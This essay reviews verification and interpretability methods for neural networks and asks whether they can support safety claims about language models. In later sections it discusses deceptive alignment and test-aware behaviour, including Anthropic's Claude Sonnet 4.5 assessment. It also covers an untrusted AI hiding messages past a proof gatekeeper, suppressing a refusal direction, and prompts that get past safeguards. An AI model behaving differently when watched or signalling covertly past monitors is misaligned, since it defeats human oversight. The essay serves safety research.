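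Merging all three neurons gives them a common range of 1 to 7. Class 1 then scores between 4 and 28 and class 2 between 17 and 59, so the ranges overlap and the proof fails. Merging only the first two neurons restores the original ranges, and the proof succeeds. (Merging ranges this way is safe here because all the weights are positive. Weights of opposite signs could cancel, which is why the actual method adds intervals instead.)

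This network doesn't need any feature to stay fixed, although the paper presents x3 as a minimal explanation. Class 2's lead is 2x1 + 2x2 + 19x3 + 10, which is positive for every allowed input. Interval arithmetic can't establish this because it loses the dependencies between neurons. With nothing fixed, it gives overlapping ranges of 0 to 22 for class 1 and 10 to 55 for class 2. Minimality is therefore guaranteed only if the verifier can settle every query on the full network. The experiments used a tool that bounds the outputs approximately, so some pixels may have stayed in the explanations only because the bounds were loose.

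The table compares searches with and without reduced networks. The last two columns give the average explanation size when the search reached its time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds.

| Images | Time, full network | Time, refinement | Pixels, full network | Pixels, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
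| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Both searches are designed to reach the same explanation eventually, so the gain is speed. Refinement also did better than any network of fixed size, though on CIFAR-10 a fixed network with 90 per cent of the neurons came very close. On the digits, a network with 10 per cent of the neurons was too coarse and left 507 pixels in the explanation, while one with 90 per cent was slow and left 373.

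The size of an explanation depends heavily on ε and on the order in which the search considers the pixels. Raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation for a digit from 59 pixels to 219. At an ε of 0.01, the average was 153 pixels when the search started with the pixels the network was least sensitive to, and 231 when it followed their order in the image. A minimal explanation is therefore not necessarily the smallest, and it does not show how the network uses the pixels in it.

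Methods that test sufficiency by sampling make the opposite error and leave out necessary pixels. For Anchors, one such method, only 25 per cent of explanations were sufficient for digits, 3 per cent for photographs and 17 per cent for traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its output does not show which explanations are sufficient. The verified explanations are always sufficient, though they may include unnecessary pixels.

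*FAME* (2026), by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, frees many pixels at once by using linear bounds to put an upper limit on how much each pixel can reduce the predicted class's lead. Checking each pixel separately would not be enough, because two pixels can be harmless alone but change the answer together. If the lead is at least 5 and three pixels can reduce it by at most 1, 2 and 4, FAME can safely free the first two together, but not all three.

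FAME refines the set of inputs instead of the network. It first computes bounds for images in which only a limited number of pixels change, which keeps the bounds tight. Once it has freed a group of pixels to vary, it allows a limited number of others to change and computes new bounds. On a convolutional digit classifier, repeated rounds cut the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122 and took 5.6 seconds. VeriX+, which relies on the verifier Marabou, took 56.7 seconds and left 160 pixels.

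The paper's abstract describes the gains as consistent, but on a fully connected traffic-sign classifier, FAME left 333 pixels and VeriX+ left 313. For the same classifier, the paper reports 243 pixels after one round and 333 after several, although further rounds should only free more pixels and so lower the count. Perhaps the averages cover different images.

### What a failed swap leaves open

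A failed swap is a clearer signal than a verifier's counterexample. It happens in the original network, so it immediately refutes the claim that the network and the algorithm match exactly under the chosen alignment. To look for failures deliberately, Asiaee more often draws interventions that seem likely to fail, then gives them less weight so that the average remains valid for the original distribution. This helped to find failures but could make confirming a high score slower, in one case taking 131 tests instead of 64.

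However, a failed swap doesn't show what to change. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons are

h1 = 0.45x1 + 0.05x2 and h2 = 0.05x1 + 0.5x2,

and it outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1. This is right for all four inputs. Suppose h1 stands for x1 and h2 for x2. Copying h1 from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an interchange-intervention accuracy of 81.25 per cent.

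A researcher could respond to the failed swaps by using a linear map that separates the two inputs again, which would make every swap succeed. Limiting the claim to certain inputs would also work, although no group of more than two inputs passes every test. The researcher might instead retrain the network, or argue that the failures are harmless because no ordinary input produces those combinations of activations. The failed swaps do not show which of these responses is best. A poor choice of which neuron to split only adds time when merging neurons, whereas in causal abstraction a more flexible alignment map can make a false explanation pass.

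Testing each step separately would give some guidance by showing where the mismatch begins. The axioms for the 2-SAT transformer provide such a test on samples. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines an exact version, in which every mechanism of the algorithm must match some part of the detailed model, but leaves open how often real abstractions meet this condition.

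Adding detail to an algorithm is not guaranteed to end in a useful result either. In the worst case, the algorithm becomes a copy of the network. A verifier can still use the full network to settle a query, but it doesn't help a reader as an explanation.

### Using different algorithms for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) offer a procedure that ends. They use several algorithms and limit each to the inputs where it fits. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Pîslar and colleagues considered this too rigid because a single failed swap was enough to break the match.

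They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Each candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which holds one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. For example, let the base be (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 5, 7). If the variable holds X + Y, the swap should change the answer from 14 to 8 + 8 = 16. If it holds only X, the swap should change it to 3 + 2 + 8 = 13.

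The candidate that holds the total fitted perfectly at every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't specify the order of the additions. The candidates for single numbers fitted well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the candidate for the total did. Between those layers, the other candidates fitted only partly, which suggests that the model had done more of the addition for some inputs than for others.

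Pîslar and colleagues divide up the inputs by testing each candidate on swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. For each candidate, they rank the inputs by how well their swaps succeed and add them to a group in that order, as long as accuracy within the group stays at or above a chosen threshold. The candidate with the largest group keeps it, and the procedure repeats with the remaining inputs. Any input that fits no other candidate goes to the trivial one. The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial candidates.

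A second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", has 64 possible inputs. With no failures allowed, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent. At a threshold of 80 per cent, single algorithms already covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

Unlike refinement, which adds detail until the verifier can settle the query, the procedure weakens the explanation until it passes. It also counts only swaps between inputs in the same group, which can make the test too easy. For example, if the algorithm's variable is X, swapping it between the 100 inputs with X = 1 should never change the answer, so a subspace that has no effect on the network would get a perfect score.

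Another weakness is that each group is a list of inputs rather than a rule, so it cannot be used to predict which algorithm would fit a new input. This hardly matters for 1,000 sums that a computer can test in full, but it would matter for ordinary text.

### Training the network to match the algorithm

Another repair changes the network to fit the abstraction. Interchange-intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, reverses alignment search by fixing the alignment and training the network. It performs a swap in the network and uses the algorithm's output after the same swap as the correct answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights, including those that produced the copied activations in the source run. If the loss is zero for every possible swap, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

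One update repairs the network that computes "x1 and x2". It raises the two main weights from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, and lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.95. All 32 swaps then succeed, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs stay the same. The algorithm is now a faithful explanation of the updated network, but not of the original, which computed the same function but failed six swaps.

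A larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images included digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images. An image classifier with standard training was right on 99.1 per cent of the training images and none of the test images. Interchange-intervention training raised test accuracy to 93.9 per cent and interchange-intervention accuracy on the test images from 20.6 to 94.9 per cent.

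That success depended on swapping digits between different positions as well as within the same position. Without the swaps between positions, interchange-intervention accuracy was 99.5 per cent on the training images but 16.9 per cent on the test images, and the network answered 0.1 per cent of the test images correctly. Even training directly on interventions can produce a match that fails on new combinations of familiar digits.

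Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT to judge how two sentences' meanings are related. Adding more training examples made it almost perfectly accurate, but its interchange-intervention accuracy stayed very low. Interchange-intervention training brought both close to 100 per cent when they aligned the variable with layer 6 or later. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) likewise notes that different alignments can give different results.

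*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in both causal abstraction and interchange-intervention training, the researcher supplies the algorithm, then either tests whether the network implements it or trains the network to do so. Lorenz and Tull make a similar distinction between explaining a finished model and building one that is interpretable by design. A high score after interchange-intervention training shows that the researcher has largely built the intended structure into the network. That is useful to someone who plans to deploy the retrained network, but it does not explain why the original behaved as it did.

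Researchers can also train a separate network to serve as the explanation. *CAuSE* (2025) uses interchange-intervention training to make a student model mirror the internal decisions of a teacher model. Verification-aware training likewise changed GPT-2's sparse autoencoder but not GPT-2 itself. Such an explanation applies to the original model only as far as the trained network matches it.

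## Whether either approach can support a safety claim about a large model

Suppose a developer claims that a language model will not give usable help with making a pathogen. An undated essay, *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, points out that such a claim means little until the developer names the system, its use, the threat and the assumptions. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the claim could mean that no failure appeared, that the model passed the evaluation, that the deployed system will not fail, or even that it cannot fail.

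If the 10,000 prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts would produce harmful help. That is a weak limit for a model with millions of users, and it does not apply to a person who keeps trying prompts until one works. A stronger claim needs a specification of the harm, a set of inputs, a link from the model's outputs to their effects in the world, and evidence about the network that covers the whole set.

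| What the argument needs | Formal verification | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of usable help | Must receive one from outside | Might identify an internal variable to use in one |
| Set of inputs | Can cover an entire set that has a mathematical description | Covers the inputs that researchers test |
| Link from outputs to effects | Only with a separate model of the world | Not supplied |
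| Evidence about the network | Proof, but for networks far smaller than current language models | Samples, including from large models |

### Defining usable help

Whether an answer gives a reader usable help depends on their skills and equipment, and on what they could already find elsewhere. The same paragraph might help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, and several answers that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss the similar requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. They conclude that a robust formal version of this requirement would need a very detailed model of the world, and that people would still disagree about borderline cases.

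A developer could instead train a classifier to score how dangerous each answer is, then require every score to stay below a threshold. This specification is precise enough for a verifier, but the proof would cover only the classifier's scores, so a dangerous answer that the classifier missed would still satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

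Another option is to require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that checking this would require a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs. Interpretability might provide one, but the specification would then depend on the alignment map. A flexible enough map can match a belief to a variable that the network does not use, and a proof about that variable would not support a safety claim.

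A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, and most deployments choose the next token partly at random. Unless the deployment excludes unlikely tokens, every text has some chance of appearing, including a harmful one. A safety claim therefore has to set an upper limit on the probability of harmful text, because a claim that it never appears would be false.

### Every prompt up to a given length

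The number of possible texts up to n tokens long grows roughly as the vocabulary size to the power n. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model and read its answers must, in the worst case, try every prompt, because the model might fail on any prompt the verifier skips.

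A verifier that can use the weights may be able to check far fewer cases than there are inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took a network that checks 16-digit card numbers and certified it on all 10¹⁶ possible strings in a tenth of a second. Each digit adds between 0 and 9 to a total, so only 145 totals are possible. Nobody knows of a comparably short list of cases that covers every request about pathogens.

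Bound propagation needs a simple region. For language models, this is usually a small box around the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The boxes tested on BERT-tiny were too small to contain a sentence with even one word changed. Larger boxes would include other sentences, but also many vectors that correspond to no text, and the bounds would be looser.

Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of how much a user has changed a request's meaning. Translating a request, putting it inside a story or spreading it over several messages changes nearly every token but not the purpose. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning. A developer could train the model so that its output changes only slowly as the embeddings change, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that this weakens the sharply focused attention that transformers need. The resulting guarantees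 also become looser with each layer.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The world model is necessary because harm depends on the effects of the AI's outputs, and without a world model the verifier can only relate inputs to outputs.

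The argument starts from the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Tests may also miss deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well because it recognises that it is being evaluated.

The world model can be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for this in a simple case. If the world model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 100 steps holds in the real world with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. This calculation assumes the 1 in 1,000 figure, which someone still has to justify.

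In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could rule out certain bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

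Dickson thinks biology is much further out of reach. Predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

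Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a world model must be sound but need not be exact, which amounts to over-approximating the world instead of a network. For instance, to show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a coarse over-approximation fails to prove some safe networks safe. Ammann admits that a full defence built on this idea is too hard for current science. Such a defence would also screen genetic sequences, not the written advice a chatbot produces.

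Martinez Suñe replies differently to Dickson, arguing that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. This answers an overstatement in Dickson's essay, but a bound on the probability of harm still needs a definition of harm and a world model.

The two sides disagree less about chatbots than their argument suggests. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, accepts in a comment on Ammann's reply that bounding the behaviour of transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. Omohundro would instead put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI would submit a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a simple program would check the proof before the solution could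 take effect.

The gatekeeper does not need to know how the AI works, but an untrusted AI might still hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only submit that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations of this kind are feasible, and objected that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility but to general AI when they discuss importance. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. These objections are decisive against the pathogen claim as stated, because persuasion, explanation and disguise all happen in ordinary language. They are much weaker against Ammann's preferred uses, such as controlling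 electrical grids and supply chains.

The proposal's main public funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has also moved towards better-defined problems. Dalrymple launched its Safeguarded AI programme. In an interview, ARIA (2025) described abandoning the selection process for one part of the programme and widening another into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. Under the revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, teams of AI agents would use this toolkit to produce formally verified products. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity as the main application, where engineers can often write the specification.

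### Replacing a language model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose to verify a language model by converting it into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time. The automaton multiplies a running weight by a number for each token, and the final weight can represent the text's probability. For example, an automaton with a single state might produce "a" with probability 1/2, produce "b" with probability 1/4 and stop with probability 1/4. The text "ab" then has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32. Weighted automata are useful because algorithms for comparing and checking them already exist.

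The conversion first rewrites attention as a calculation that processes the tokens in order. Suppose three tokens have weights of 1, 3 and 4 before dividing by the total, and values of 8, 4 and 2. After two tokens, the weighted average is (1 × 8 + 3 × 4)/4 = 5. The third token changes it to (4 × 5 + 4 × 2)/8 = 3.5, the weighted average of all three. The calculation therefore needs to store only the total weight and the current average. The published formula divides by the total a second time at the end, but removing that division corrects it. However, the weights depend on the last token, so the calculation needs that token before it processes the first.

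The second step makes a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on that beginning followed by that ending. If the table is a sum of r simple patterns, like those in the singular value decomposition of the maximum-of-four transformer, an automaton with r states can reproduce it exactly. An automaton with fewer states only approximates the table, with an error that depends on the patterns left out.

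For GPT-2's vocabulary, a table of beginnings and endings of up to two tokens would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The table grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings and endings, which Agarwal and colleagues recognise as a fundamental bottleneck. Their theory covers a single attention layer, and they have not tried the method on a real transformer.

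They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. The number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with the length of the texts. A model that passes could still occasionally produce harmful texts, even if the automaton never does. The test adds up the differences in probability over all texts, and a sum of 0.01 would allow the model to produce harmful texts 0.5 per cent of the time.

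### Writing a network from its specification

Bhattacharjee and colleagues start with a specification and ask a language model to write the weights, so there is no trained network to explain. In addition to their original 15 networks, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 thirty new specifications for checksums, routing tables, tax schedules and calendars. They certified 25 of its first attempts as exact, and the other five, the tax schedules, stayed within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole dollar tested.

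The certificates also show where a network stops working. One network that finds the shortest path through a graph is exact for distances up to 4,096 but outputs 4,096 for every longer distance. Others give wrong answers without warning when the input falls outside the stated set, so the software that calls them has to check each input first.

All these tasks have complete specifications, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler when the rule is all that is needed. The method could be useful for exact parts inside a larger learned system, but it cannot be used to write a safe general chatbot, because nobody can specify the rule that such a network should follow.

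### Finding one mechanism does not rule out another

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that marks a request as dangerous. Suppressing it makes the model answer requests it normally refuses, and activating it makes the model refuse harmless ones. This would be good evidence that the direction controls refusals on the tested prompts, but it would not establish the pathogen claim, which covers every prompt.

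An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model even when a safety claim about that model is false. Suppose d is 1 if a request contains a dangerous phrase in plain language and 0 otherwise, and the model refuses exactly when d is 1. The explanation "the model refuses when d is 1" is then correct for every input, and every interchange intervention on d will support it. But if the model can also read coded messages, it will answer a dangerous request written in code, because d is still 0.

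To rule out other routes to a harmful answer, researchers would have to bound what the rest of the network can do. Gross and colleagues did this for the maximum-of-four transformer, but small errors compounded badly even in one layer. Searching for more mechanisms can reveal more risks, but researchers have no general way to know when they have found every mechanism. The two GPT-2 circuits have almost no connections in common, so a search that stops after finding one could miss the other.

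Researchers can still disprove a safety claim by finding a mechanism that leads the model to give harmful help and showing that a real prompt activates it. They can do this without explaining the rest of the network.

### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Developers have begun to use internal evidence to check whether their behavioural tests are misleading. In Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the test. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations connected with this recognition and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

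This experiment helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its behavioural results and did not require a complete explanation of the model. But it could not show that the researchers had suppressed every representation of being tested, or that the model had no other reason to behave differently after release. It therefore supports a conclusion only about those tests, which is much weaker than a claim about all prompts.

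Researchers disagree about how strong a safety claim interpretability could eventually support. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that it would not reliably find deceptive AI but could be useful alongside other imperfect safeguards.

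Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They think internal evidence is needed because behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment. But they think it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for the most important failures. They list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using these methods. Such confidence could come from the wrong explanations that score well on intervention tests.

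### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, so finding a proof is much less of an obstacle than it was. Donaldson (2026) describes how much work proofs used to take. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and its main proofs take about 165,000 lines. A language model can now suggest the proof while a separate program checks it, so nobody has to trust the model. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle, an AI agent from Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

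The checker does not verify that the theorem expresses what its users intended. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on what AI agents can do, describes how a proof could pass all its checks and still leave the running system unmonitored if part of the safety condition is vacuous. Donaldson therefore thinks careful review and testing of specifications matter more now that AI writes the proofs.

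RESI, a new research institute whose founders include cryptographers, hopes to define safety precisely enough to design systems around it, as cryptographers did for vague concepts in their own field. AI can help with specifications by suggesting definitions and finding cases where two of them conflict, but people still have to decide which definition of usable help captures what they care about.

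AI also cannot guarantee that a short proof exists. If a deterministic model accepts prompts only up to a fixed length, any true statement about its answers can be proved by running the model on every prompt, which is infeasible for 10⁹⁴ prompts. An AI mathematician might find shortcuts for larger networks, as researchers did for the maximum-of-four transformer. But Donaldson points out that a clever language model cannot shrink a system's state space, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason why errors stay small.

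A prover also cannot help if the claim is false. A single prompt that gets past a model's safeguards disproves the claim that no prompt can. For current chatbots, a powerful AI may therefore be more useful for finding such prompts than for proving that none exist.

Donaldson's own project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once, which the new provers make practical. The specification is unusually clear because the weights and the preceding tokens determine exactly what the software should compute. A proof would show that the software computes the model's function correctly, but the model's answers could still be dangerous.

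### Claims within reach

Some useful guarantees don't require a definition of harmful language. *Containment Verification* covers the actions an AI agent can take if all its effects on the outside world pass through a verified interface. The interface might prevent the agent from ordering laboratory supplies without a person's approval. The guarantee fails if the agent has another route to the network, or if the hardware or operating system is faulty. It also excludes properties that depend on the meaning of the model's text, such as truthfulness, so it would not stop the agent from explaining to a user what to order.

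Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a guarantee at a later step, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In Omohundro's version, the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The specification then requires only that the machine check each sequence against a list, which is far easier to verify than a prediction of harm. This protection would work whichever model gave the advice, but only on machines that have it and that nobody has tampered with.

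For physical systems, Ammann describes pairing an advanced, unverified controller with a simpler, trusted one. Before each step, the system checks whether the trusted controller could still bring it back to safety after the next steps. If not, the trusted controller takes over. The check may need to look only two steps ahead. Current verifiers can settle many queries about small controllers such as the ACAS Xu networks, but the guarantee relies on an accurate model of the physical system.

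A small monitor that reads a language model's activations is another realistic target. Verifiers can already handle small sentence classifiers like those in the 2026 competition, so the monitor's size need not be an obstacle. A proof could show that the monitor raises an alarm for every activation vector in a given box. Someone would still have to show that all dangerous requests produce activations inside that box, and the current bounds for sparse replacement networks are too loose to help much.

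Interpretability can help show that a harmful mechanism is unlikely, even when it cannot rule one out. Suppose that, before an audit, there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden mechanism for giving harmful help. If the audit would find such a mechanism 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.04/0.94, or about 4 per cent. If the audit would find it only 10 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting mechanisms in test models, but a mechanism that arose during ordinary training may be harder to find.
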